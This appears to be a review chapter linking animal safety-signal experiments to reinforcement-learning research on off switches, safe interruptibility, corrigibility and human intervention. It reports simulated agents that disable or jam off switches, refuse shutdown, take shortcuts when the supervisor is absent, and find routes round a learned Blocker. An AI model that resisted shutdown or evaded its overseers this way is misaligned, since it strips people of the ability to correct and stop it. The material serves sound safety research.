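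The rats were later given the lever again, without drugs or shocks. Those that had heard the sound while on morphine pressed more when pressing produced it. Amphetamine had no such detectable effect. In a final experiment, the lever made no sound for the first ten minutes. The two groups pressed about equally until the sound came back, and only then did the morphine group press more. If these rats had been pressing to get the sound, the morphine group should have pressed more from the start, because the sound had a higher value for them.

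A Q-learning robot would behave the same way. Lloyd and Dayan describe such algorithms, which store values without a model of what leads to what, as a possible explanation of habits. Suppose engineers made a green lamp more valuable to the robot while it could not act. The stored value of the action that turns the lamp on would not change until the robot took that action again and saw the lamp.

Safety signals do not always reinforce behaviour. Fernando and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats first learned, without having to do anything, that a signal meant no shock. They then failed to learn a new response that produced the signal, although other rats learned one that produced a signal for sugar pellets. This may be because relief is rewarding only when there is something to fear, and the rats faced no shocks at that stage.

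An older experiment by Weisman and Litner fits this explanation. Their rats also learned passively that a tone meant safety, then heard it while turning a wheel to avoid shocks. The rats sped up when the tone followed fast turning and slowed down when it followed slow turning. A safety signal can therefore reward slower responding as well as faster responding.

### A coloured square that means safety

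Fisher and Urcelay (2024), in *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans*, tested whether people respond the same way. In Experiment 1, 72 people saw striped patches on a computer screen. Patches with stripes near one angle, such as 90 degrees, came before an unpleasant picture, and patches with stripes near 0 degrees did not. People could cancel the picture by pressing the space bar a second before it was due. They then saw an aqua square for three seconds. Because the timing varied, they tended to press many times.

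Fisher and Urcelay tested whether the square would reinforce pressing during patches that had no history of danger. They stopped showing the unpleasant picture, without telling the participants, and introduced new patches at 45 and 135 degrees, halfway between the old ones. Pressing produced the square during only one of the new patches, and people pressed more during that one.

People might have pressed just because they liked making something appear, so the next two experiments compared the trained signal with a new one. In the first, the new signal was also a square and differed only in colour, and 55 people pressed equally for both. In the second, the new signal differed in shape as well, and 74 people pressed more for the trained signal, producing it on an average of 4.3 of the eight trials, against 3.6 for the new one.

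People may have treated the similar square as another sign of safety. Pigeons behaved somewhat like this in an experiment by Dinsmoor and Sears, in which pressing a pedal prevented a shock and produced a tone. The further the experimenters moved the tone from its original pitch, the less the birds pressed.

Experiment 4 repeated the first experiment in a laboratory, with a loud tone in place of the picture, and 41 people again pressed more for the safety signal. In Experiment 5, another 54 people saw both new patches at once and had to click on one with a mouse, a response they had not practised. Their preference for the trained signal was weaker. It was not quite significant over all eight trials but was significant over the first four, which Fisher and Urcelay analysed separately after seeing that responding had dropped.

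The square might also have worked as a clue, because someone who presses and sees the signal for a successful escape could conclude that the patch had been dangerous. Fisher and Urcelay checked this in Experiment 5 by asking how likely each new patch was to be followed by something unpleasant. The average ratings were 5.4 for the patch with the trained signal and 5.0 for the other, a difference that was not significant. This makes the explanation less likely, though the small difference was in the direction it predicts.

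### Does the warning become a promise?

Researchers can also study whether safety acts as a reward by measuring dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Its brief rises and falls resemble the prediction error in an actor-critic model. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (Oleson and Cheer, 2013) describes recordings from rats' nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. A light came on two seconds before a series of shocks. Pressing a lever prevented or ended the shocks and started 20 safe seconds, marked by a tone.

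Dopamine rose during the tone, whether the rat had avoided the shocks or escaped after they began. It also rose at the warning light when the rat was about to avoid the shocks, but fell when the rat was about to fail to avoid them. Oleson and Cheer propose that training changes what the light predicts. At first it predicts shock, so dopamine falls and the rat freezes. As the rat learns to press in time, the light becomes the earliest predictor of safety, and the dopamine it triggers encourages the rat to press.

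Oleson and Cheer recorded only from rats that already avoided the shocks about half the time, so they did not observe this change. Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, found the opposite pattern in nine trained rats, whose dopamine fell at the warning tone even though the analysis left out trials in which they failed to respond. The shocks were milder than in the earlier study, and the rats had also learned to press levers for food and company. Either might explain the difference.

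The evidence that safety itself is rewarding is stronger. In *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety*, Macdonald, Ma and colleagues (2026) silenced an input to the nucleus accumbens just after mice had avoided a shock. The mice then avoided shocks less reliably. In a reinforcement learning model, a lower value of safety accounted for this, with no significant change in how fast the mice learned. When mice instead had to run to avoid a puff of air, silencing the same input made them give up sooner as the distance increased.

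*Role of the Nucleus Accumbens in Signaled Avoidance Actions* reports that the nucleus accumbens is active when animals respond to a warning but is not needed for avoidance. These signals therefore do not show that the region controls avoidance.

### What happens when the signal disappears

If a safety signal rewards avoidance, taking it away should make avoidance fade sooner. Beck and colleagues trained rats to press a lever to avoid shocks, and for half of them a light flashed during the three safe minutes between trials. The experimenters then removed both the shocks and the light. Females that had trained with the light stopped avoiding sooner than females that had trained without it, but in males the light made no difference.

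In *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning*, Radell, Beck and colleagues (2015) reproduced this difference with an actor-critic model. They gave the simulated females twice the penalty for shocks and a critic that learned more slowly. The larger penalty made the simulated females learn to avoid faster, as real females did. The critic's slower learning rate made the loss of the light affect their behavior. The model represents sex with only two settings, so it shows one way the difference could arise, and other settings might produce it too.

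In the model, the flashing light can gain a positive value although no reward comes with it. The critic adds up the values of everything present. The box is present during shocks, so its value becomes negative, and the light has to make up the difference when the rat is safe. Suppose the box has a value of −2, the next warning has a value of −4, and the discount factor is 0.9 for each ten seconds. When the warning is three minutes away, it counts as only −0.6, so the light must have a value of +1.4 to bring the total to −0.6. When the warning is thirty seconds away, it counts as −2.9, so the light must have a value of −0.9.

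The simulations followed this pattern. When Radell and colleagues cut the safe interval to 30 seconds, the light took on a negative value, and removing it made the simulated females slower to stop avoiding. In another version, the interval lasted three minutes and the light was on for only 30 seconds of it. Removing the light sped up the extinction of avoidance if it had come at the start of the interval, but had no effect if it had come at the end. A safety signal may therefore lose its appeal when it mainly predicts that the next threat is close.

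*Acquisition and Extinction of Human Avoidance Behavior* reports the effect in both sexes, not only in females. In that study, people who had trained with a safety signal between trials stopped avoiding sooner after the signal disappeared.

### A green lamp in the warehouse

These experiments suggest that when people repeatedly interrupt an agent, a cue that reliably means no interruption is coming could start to guide the agent's behaviour, or to reward whatever the agent does to produce the cue. The agent could then still perform the dangerous act whenever the cue is present, even if it holds back at other times.

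Suppose a green lamp at the corridor entrance lights up when the stop button is out of use. When the lamp is off, one stop can lower the value a Q-learning robot assigns to entering from 9 to 6.3, less than the 7 it assigns to going round. When the lamp is on, nobody can stop the robot, so the value stays at 9. If the robot keeps separate values for the two situations, it will enter whenever the lamp is on, even if people are inside.

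The rat experiments support this part of the prediction only indirectly. When the sound suppressed the rats' avoidance, they just pressed the lever less. The robot's precaution is to go around the corridor, so if the green lamp suppresses that precaution, the robot enters the corridor. Experiments on discriminated punishment provide closer evidence, because animals in them hold back mainly when the cue for punishment is present.

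The green lamp could also reward the robot for turning it on. Suppose an actor-critic robot assigns being at the entrance a value of 7 with the lamp off and 9 with it on. If one of its actions turns the lamp on, the prediction error is 0.9 × 9 − 7, or +1.1, and the robot becomes more likely to repeat that action. The calculation is the same whether the robot waited for the supervisor to finish testing the button or unplugged the button itself.

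A designer could use this effect, as Weisman and Litner did when they rewarded their rats for turning the wheel slowly. The lamp would strengthen waiting if it came on only after the robot had waited for the corridor to empty.

### What an experiment would have to show

To test whether the cue guides the dangerous act, experimenters would first have to train the robot with a lamp that predicts the absence of stops but is unrelated to whether people are in the corridor. If the lamp usually came on when the corridor was empty, the robot could reasonably treat it as a sign that driving in was safe. A second robot should get as many stops and lamp signals, but with no connection between them.

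The experimenters would then disconnect the button and put simulated people in the corridor, with the lamp on in some trials and off in others. The results would support the prediction if the first agent mostly stayed out with the lamp off but, with the lamp on, drove in about as often as it had before it was ever stopped. The second agent should show no such difference. If the first agent stayed out in both cases, it would have learned to avoid the dangerous act despite the lamp.

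To test whether the cue is a reward, experimenters would need something like Fernando and colleagues' two levers. The agent would have two equally effective ways of preventing a stop, both followed by the same deliveries, but only one would turn on the lamp. If the cue is a reward, the agent should prefer the option that turns on the lamp, and should switch when the experimenters move the lamp to the other option. Repeating the test with an unfamiliar lamp of a clearly different colour and shape, like the new signal in Fisher and Urcelay's third experiment, would show whether the agent prefers any change in its surroundings.

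The result may depend on what else the agent can observe. After pressing the silent lever, a rat was safe, but nothing around it showed this, because the box looked and sounded just as it did before a shock. A robot with the same limitation could prefer the option with the lamp because it could use the lamp to tell a safe state from a dangerous one. A robot whose inputs already included the state of the stop button wouldn't need the lamp for this, and after enough training it should value the two options equally.

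## Off-switch experiments with simple reinforcement learners

A green lamp can reward the warehouse robot only if the robot has learned that being stopped reduces its reward. Programmers largely decide whether it learns this, because they choose the algorithm and how to record each stop. Since 2016, researchers have worked out mathematically which simple learners adapt to being stopped, and have tested several in small simulated worlds where the agent can disable its own off switch.

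### Learning as if nobody will press the button again

Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that neither resists being interrupted nor tries to be interrupted. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however people interrupt it during learning, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best with no further interruptions.

Their model of a stop has three parts. A trigger, I(s), gives the probability that something calls for a stop in state s. The interruption policy, π_INT, supplies the forced actions. The third part, θ, is the probability that the agent complies when the trigger fires. Together with the agent's own policy, π, these determine how likely it is to take an action a:

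probability of a = θ · I(s) · π_INT(a) + [1 − θ · I(s)] · π(a)

The agent counts as safely interruptible only if, for any trigger and interruption policy, its own policy approaches the best one as θ rises towards 1.

Orseau and Armstrong let θ start below 1 because an agent that always complies may never learn what happens past the point where it is stopped. If a supervisor stopped the warehouse robot every time it entered the corridor, the robot would never learn that the corridor leads to the shelves. Their proof therefore requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while gradually exploring at random less often. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from any other, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace.

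One schedule that satisfies the exploration conditions has the agent act at random with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and ignore a stop command with the same probability. On the hundredth visit, both probabilities are 10 per cent. If the supervisor calls for a stop on every visit, the agent completes a random action with probability 1/n on the nth visit, or 1 per cent on the hundredth. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops experimenting, but it completes only about 14 random actions on average in the first million visits. With four actions to choose from, that is three or four random tries of each.

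Few people would accept an emergency brake that fails one time in ten. The robot has less need to ignore interruptions when the supervisor lets it complete many trips, because those trips give it the experience it needs. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, could approach 1 faster in the general case.

Under these conditions, Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates values using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forced the agent to do something else. They call this version Safe-Sarsa.

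They also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. The agent's average shortfall disappears over time, though it may still make occasional mistakes. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable learner must come to resist interruption.

### A corridor, a detour and a jammed button

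Suppose a delivery through the corridor earns the robot 10 points, and the detour earns 8 because it takes more time and energy. Halfway along the corridor, the robot can drive on to the shelves or turn back and end the trip with 0 points. On half of the trips, a supervisor forces it to turn back. This example leaves out discounting and random slips.

Sarsa learns from what the robot actually does at the halfway point, which is worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half. It therefore values the corridor at the average, 5, so the robot takes the detour, which is worth 8.

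A Q-learning agent values the corridor by the action that looks best there, which is driving on. If the programmers record the stop as a replaced action, the agent therefore values the corridor at 10 and keeps using it.

If they instead record the stop as an effect of the robot's own action, driving on seems to fail on half the trips and to be worth only 5, so the Q-learning robot takes the detour too.

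The table also includes a third option, in which the robot jams the stop button, loses 1 point, and then drives through undisturbed.

| Learner and record of the stop | Corridor | Detour | Jam the button, then use the corridor | Choice if jamming is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa, replaced action | 5 | 8 | 9 | Jam the button |
| Safe-Sarsa, replaced action | 10 | 8 | 9 | Use the corridor |
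| Q-learning, replaced action | 10 | 8 | 9 | Use the corridor |
| Q-learning, effect of its own action | 5 | 8 | 9 | Jam the button |

The robots have learned that being stopped reduces their reward. The same robots will either take a detour that leaves the button alone or jam the button, depending only on which loses less reward.

The robots that keep using the corridor earn an average of 5 points a trip while the stops continue, 3 fewer than on the detour. Accepting that loss makes sense only if the button is an emergency brake. Engineers who want a robot to learn from stops usually attach a penalty to them.

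### A button that disables the off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of the same choice. A gridworld is a simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct path crosses a square where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted. If interrupted, it stays there until step 100, still losing a point per step. The agent can instead take a longer path and first step on a button that disables the interruption.

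Leike and colleagues report that using the button makes a difference of only 4 points in their plots of safe performance, which count uninterrupted runs. This corresponds to four extra steps. Suppose the direct path takes 10 steps and the button path 14:

| Route | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 50 − 10 = 40 | −100 | −30 |
| Button first | 50 − 14 = 36 | Cannot happen | 36 |

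Pressing the button gains an average of 66 points for an agent that counts the interruptions, but loses 4 points for one that treats them as replaced actions. By the rule from the timeout experiments, the first agent should avoid the pause, because carrying on is worth much more than standing still.

Leike and colleagues tested A2C, an actor-critic method, and Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning. Both use small neural networks instead of a table of values. The researchers trained each learner for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the published curves average 15 runs. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow went directly to the goal, according to the researchers' employer, DeepMind (2017).

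Rainbow's indifference depended on which action the program recorded when an interruption began. The agent might propose moving left while the simulation made it push up against a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that Rainbow learned from the push instead of the proposed move. If the program had recorded the proposed move, Rainbow would have seen a move to the left fail for no visible reason, which would have given it an incentive to press the button.

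They also switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up rewards over several steps before making an estimate. Some of those steps could involve forced actions, and the algorithm would then no longer be fully indifferent to them.

### A supervisor who is sometimes away

The same two learners failed another test in the same way. In the absent-supervisor gridworld, a yellow square lies on a shortcut to the goal. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on it if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to take the long way every time, and their safety score subtracted the 30 points whether or not the supervisor was present.

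Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. This is discriminated punishment, as in Solomon's example of a dog that learns to wait until it is outdoors, except that here the cue is the presence of the punisher. The agents had no incentive to do otherwise, since the shortcut carried no penalty without supervision.

Rainbow ignored the interruptions in one gridworld, but in the other its behavior depended on whether the supervisor was present. It could ignore a forced action but not a penalty, because a penalty counts as part of the reward. An algorithm that is safe to interrupt can therefore still learn to misbehave when the supervisor is absent, if the supervisor uses penalties.

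Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, which work only if the agent cannot detect them. If the agent in this gridworld could not tell whether the supervisor was there, it would lose an average of 15 points by stepping on the yellow square. That outweighs the six steps saved by the shortcut, which would be worth taking only if the chance of an inspection were below 20 per cent. They also suggest penalising the agent for any statistical link between its behaviour and the supervisor's presence.

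If the agents' restraint had spread to unpunished situations, as it did in some animals, they would have earned a better safety score.

### Which next action the learner counts

Leike and colleagues attributed the off-switch result to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa or A2C, learns the value of the behaviour it is following. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn the value of one way of behaving while following another. According to their explanation, only on-policy learners adapt to being overridden.

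Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this is the wrong distinction. They added a rule to the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The rule gives the probability that each action is carried out, given the state and the agent's policy. It can represent a supervisor's stop, a speed limit, a worn motor or damage to the agent.

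In the ordinary model, several ways of defining a good policy lead to the same behaviour. Langlois and Everitt found that they come apart once something can change the agent's actions, and compared four:

- Q-learning assumes that the best-looking action will follow.
- Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, which is the change that Orseau and Armstrong had proposed.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually carried out.
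- An evolution strategy doesn't estimate the value of single actions at all. It tries out whole policies, sees how much reward each one earns, and makes new variants of those that did best.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best without any overrides, provided the agent tries every action often enough. Virtual Sarsa does this even though, unlike Q-learning, it is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the agent's current policy. In the corridor, it uses the action the robot would have chosen at the halfway point, which is to drive on, and so values the corridor at 10. The result depends on whether the estimate uses the action the agent would have chosen or the one it was made to take.

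The two learners that respond to overrides are both on-policy, but they respond differently. Suppose a speed limiter halts the robot nine times out of ten when it tries to drive fast. Empirical Sarsa learns the value of driving fast from the times the robot actually does so, so it keeps trying to drive fast. It also takes into account later delays from the limiter, so it prefers routes without one. The evolution strategy learns to choose those routes too, but it also learns to drive slowly where the limiter is active, because it learns only from how much reward robots earn, and slow robots earn more there.

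Langlois and Everitt call these two incentives adversarial state incentives and adversarial policy incentives. An agent with the first kind has reason to steer towards situations where nobody will override it, for example by disabling an off switch. An agent with the second kind also has reason to shape its present choices, or even the structure of its policy, so that the override does not take effect. Only an agent of the second kind could fool a supervisor who reads its internal workings before letting it proceed. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither incentive.

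### Why the same agents drank the whisky

To test these predictions, Langlois and Everitt trained all four learners 15 times each on the off-switch gridworld and on another of Leike and colleagues' environments, called whisky and gold. There, the agent walks towards gold worth 50 points and can drink a flask of whisky on the way for 5 points. After drinking, it takes a random step nine times out of ten. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller board and made the drunken steps tend away from the gold, since random steps do little harm on a small board.

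| Learner | On-policy? | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes | No |

People would want an agent to leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky, but no learner did both. Some drank the whisky, and others disabled the switch.

Both results have the same cause. A drunken step, like a stop, is an action the agent did not choose. Suppose the way to the gold takes 6 steps through the whisky and 8 steps around it. A learner that ignores unchosen actions expects to drink and then walk straight to the gold, earning 5 + 50 − 6 = 49 points, compared with 42 for going around. If the random steps stretch the journey to 60 steps, it earns −5. Its estimate is correct for an agent that could walk straight, and no amount of staggering changes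 it. Q-learning makes the same mistake when it leads a simulated walker along the edge of a cliff.

Leike and colleagues had already seen this with Rainbow. The usual version drank the whisky, but Rainbow avoided it when they replaced its Q-learning rule with Sarsa's. They changed nothing else in the program, so this is good evidence that the update rule caused the difference.

Langlois and Everitt's table shows each learner's most likely choice after 100 million training steps, but some learners settled less consistently than others. Late in training, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the off switch. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate, which let individual runs alternate between strategies. The mathematical result applies to a shrinking learning rate, so the rise does not contradict it. But engineers often use fixed learning rates, and a robot that is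 indifferent to its off switch only most of the time may still disable it.

In a third environment, with each learner trained 100 times, the evolution strategy learned to evade a supervisor and the two indifferent learners did not.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both gridworlds by recording stops and drunken steps differently. If the designer records a drunken step as the step the agent intended, the stagger counts as part of the environment. A Q-learning agent then learns that whisky makes its intended steps fail, and walks round the flask. The designer can still record a stop as the action that replaced the agent's choice. For the warehouse robot, the designer would record the executed action when the supervisor presses the button and the intended action when a wheel slips. This requires knowing beforehand which disturbances the robot should learn to prevent. The method fails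 if the override depends on the agent's whole policy and not just on the action it picked, because the record of a single step then leaves out part of the cause.

### When the clock runs out

Many stops in reinforcement learning are automatic time limits that involve no supervisor. Programmers commonly end a training episode after a fixed number of steps and start a new one so that the agent sees more varied situations. They then have to decide what value to assign to the last recorded state.

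Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. If the task ends when time runs out, no more reward follows, so the learner should move its estimate towards r, the final reward. If the time limit exists only for training, the task would have continued, so the learner should move its estimate towards r + γ · V(s′), where V(s′) is its own estimate of the last state's value. Using such an estimate in place of rewards not yet received is called bootstrapping.

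Pardo and colleagues show the difference in a gridworld with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1 point, standing still is free, and every episode ends after three steps. They trained three versions of Q-learning:

- The standard version treated the time limit as a true ending but could not see the clock. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.
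- The second version also treated the limit as a true ending, but knew how many steps remained. It went for a goal within reach and otherwise stood still.
- The third version estimated the value beyond the limit. It learned to walk to the 50-point goal from anywhere on the board, although no training episode lasted more than three steps.

The third method also worked for a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Another robot, which received its remaining time as an input and got no reward for anything after the episode ended, learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance.

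Pardo and colleagues note that estimating the value beyond a cut-off works for any early ending that does not come from the environment. A supervisor's stop can be such an ending. Suppose a stop halfway along the corridor ends the episode, so there is no next action to record. If the programmers treat this as a true ending, the stopped trips count as 0 and the corridor is worth 5. If they fill in the estimated value of the halfway point, the stopped trips count as 10 and the corridor is worth 10. The robot therefore has a reason to take the detour in the first case but not in the second, as it did with the other ways of recording the stop.

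If the supervisor stops every trip at the halfway point, the robot never sees what follows, so its estimate of the rest of the trip is only its initial guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from many different places so that the agent also learns about states it would seldom reach from a fixed start. In the warehouse, engineers could start some trips at the far end of the corridor. Unlike Orseau and Armstrong's schedule, this would give the robot the missing experience without making it ignore the button.

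Mistakes about time limits can also spoil learning from old data. Many programs use experience replay, which means they store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. How often an agent runs out of time changes as its behaviour improves, so old records of endings become misleading. Earlier researchers had found that a large store of past steps badly slowed learning in one gridworld. Pardo and colleagues removed almost all of that slowdown by estimating the value beyond the time limit.

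A known deadline creates a different incentive. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the agent can wait safely and earn nothing, or jump into a trap that gives 1 point at once and then takes away 1 point for every further step. An agent that knows its remaining time learns to wait until the last moment and jump, because the episode ends before it loses any points. In another example, a car is stuck in a queue, and a driver that knows its remaining time adjusts how often it risks overtaking into oncoming traffic as that time changes.

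Orseau and Armstrong leave such announced stops as an open problem. If a robot shuts down every night at two, its owner wants it to accept the shutdown but also to prepare for it, such as by not starting a job it would have to abandon. A learner that ignores stops completely will not prepare. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that announced stops may need an entirely different solution.

### Interruptions that end the episode

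Möhn tried to measure how much repeated interruptions change the behaviour of ordinary reinforcement learners. The task was cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart left and right. Whenever the cart went more than 1 unit to the right of centre, an interruption ended the episode with a reward of 0. Möhn trained Q-learning and a form of Sarsa with and without these interruptions, in at least 156 training rounds of 200 episodes each, and recorded the cart's position.

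| Learner | Average position without interruptions | Average position with interruptions | Shift to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | −0.056 | −0.116 | 0.060 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | 0.087 |

Both learners stayed further from the side where the interruptions happened, and Q-learning shifted at least as far as Sarsa. This does not contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, because the experiment recorded each interruption as a consequence of moving right. With interruptions recorded that way, Q-learning should learn to avoid the right side as much as Sarsa does.

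The shifts are small, however, at less than a fifth of the normal spread in the cart's position. To make the comparison fair, Möhn discarded everything that happened after an uninterrupted cart first crossed the line, but was unsure whether this was enough. An earlier version of the experiment had given quite different numbers on every run. In the later version, some of the position records changed again after appearing stable for millions of steps, and Möhn could not explain why. Möhn concluded that the experiment had raised more questions than it answered. The cart also could not disable the interruption, so the experiment could show at most a preference for one side of the track.

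### When one agent's stop is another's lesson

Agents that share an environment can learn from each other's interruptions, even if each one ignores its own. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind him. Bob's car loses a little reward for following too closely but gains more by reaching its destination faster when Adam doesn't brake, so it learns to tailgate. Adam can then no longer brake when there is snow on the road, even though nobody has tampered with his brake.

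The original definition is hard to apply to such cases because the best behaviour for one car depends on what the other does, which keeps changing as both learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define the property in terms of the learning steps. The agents must still explore everything, and what an agent learns from a given action in a given state must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

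Q-learning meets this condition if each agent observes every other agent's actions and learns a value for every combination of actions. If each agent learns values only for its own actions, it can fail to meet it even in a very simple game. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. The second agent currently prefers 1 and picks at random 10 per cent of the time, so it chooses 0 on 5 per cent of turns. A supervisor then starts forcing it to choose 1 on nine turns out of ten, and its chance of choosing 0 drops to 0.5 per cent. The first agent now almost never earns a point by choosing 0, and it has no way to detect that the interruptions are the reason.

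El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by telling every agent when any of them is interrupted and deleting those steps from the data. They prove that this works if the chance of an interruption depends only on the state and the agents' actions, not on the outcome. A supervisor who presses the button after seeing a trip go wrong breaks this condition, and deleting those trips makes the action look better than it is. Deleting trips does not have this effect if the supervisor responds to something the robots can also see, such as the amber lamp.

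### Goals that accept a change

All these methods treat a stop as a disturbance after which the agent resumes the same task. But people sometimes want to stop an agent to change its goal. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to rewrite an agent's goal so that the agent has no incentive to resist such a change. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if removing any possibility of an authorised update to it would not change the best actions under it.

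The rewritten goal gives the agent a way to refuse any update or shutdown without penalty. The agent then estimates how much reward each action would earn under its original goal if it refused. It immediately receives that estimate as its reward, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Later rewards do not count, so the agent gains nothing by protecting its future.

Applied to the corridor with a bonus of 1 point for accepting, the rewards would look like this:

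| Action | Refuse stops | Accept stops |
|---|---|---|
| Use the corridor | 10 | 11 |
| Jam the button, then use the corridor | 9 | 10 |
| Take the detour | 8 | 9 |

The robot never does better by jamming the button, because refusing would have the same effect without any loss of reward. Accepting is better than refusing because it earns the bonus, so the robot uses the corridor and stops when told to.

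The result is the same as with Q-learning and replaced actions, but the method is meant to cover more cases. Hudson argues that Orseau and Armstrong's approach works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signal. That seems too strict, since Rainbow ignored a visible disabling button. But a replaced action leaves the agent's goal unchanged, so it is a poor description of an update that gives the agent a new one.

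Hudson tested the idea in an extended off-switch gridworld with two interruption squares, one for authorised shutdowns and one for unauthorised ones. Each square shut the agent down 90 per cent of the time unless the agent had pressed a button to disable it. Agents could also refuse an authorised shutdown at no cost. Hudson trained each type of agent with 64 random seeds. These are the results when only the authorised shutdown was active:

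| Agent | Disabled the shutdown | Refused it | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actor-critic | 0% | 86% | 8% |
| Large reward for being shut down | 0% | 83% | 9% |
| Unable to refuse | 80% | 0% | 2% |
| Rewritten goal | 0% | 0% | 92% |

The third row shows what can happen when designers remove only the most obvious way of resisting shutdown. The agents that could not refuse learned to press the disabling button, which the others did not need. Agents with the rewritten goal accepted almost every shutdown signal they received. When both authorised and unauthorised shutdowns were active, these agents also learned in most runs to disable the unauthorised one.

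Hardly any agents sought shutdown for the large reward, even though it was worth 128 points and the goal only 32. All the agents had first practised reaching the goal while refusing shutdown, and those in the second row could discover the large reward only by accepting a shutdown. The rewritten goal gave its bonus on every step, which probably made accepting shutdown much easier to learn, much as frequent attacks helped the players in the planets game.

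In Hudson's second experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit from then on. Agents with the rewritten goal accepted 95 to 98 per cent of updates, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents that could not refuse updates learned to leave supervised fruit alone. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised pieces per test, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. They also picked fewer ripe pieces.

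Hudson's proof assumes that the agent has learned the rewritten goal, and these experiments test that only in small gridworlds. The agent also needs a way of refusing that works at least some of the time during training, or it has no experience on which to base its estimates. The incentive to leave the button alone disappears if the agent loses no reward by jamming it. In the corridor example, jamming would then earn the robot 11 points with stops accepted, the same as using the corridor with the button intact, so it would have no reason to prefer either.

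## Robots trained to avoid human intervention

Learners that ignore replaced actions work well with an emergency brake, but many roboticists want the robot to learn from being stopped. A person who grabs the controls has usually seen the robot do something wrong, so designers use the intervention as a punishment, attaching a penalty to it and training the robot to avoid it. But the robot can usually avoid intervention in many ways, and the designer may want only one of them.

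### Blocking an Atari player

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this early on with three Atari games. They counted one outcome in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

In a study by Saunders and colleagues, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

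Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths on the first level fell from about one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could score more by dying. If it died at the right moment, it replayed part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed because the scene looked unlike its training examples. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the Blocker,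 which cut deaths to a twentieth. The agent needed only random exploration to find a death the Blocker missed, so an agent can evade a supervisor without having learned anything about supervisors.

Saunders and colleagues trained a second set of agents to test whether the penalty alone would keep them safe. A person blocked these agents at first, but afterwards they received only the penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could get in a whole game, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

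In Pong, the researchers traced the problem by counting how often a trained agent that still had the Blocker tried to enter the forbidden zone:

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per 100 games, still learning | Attempts per 100 games, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Always the likeliest action | 7.9 | 0 |

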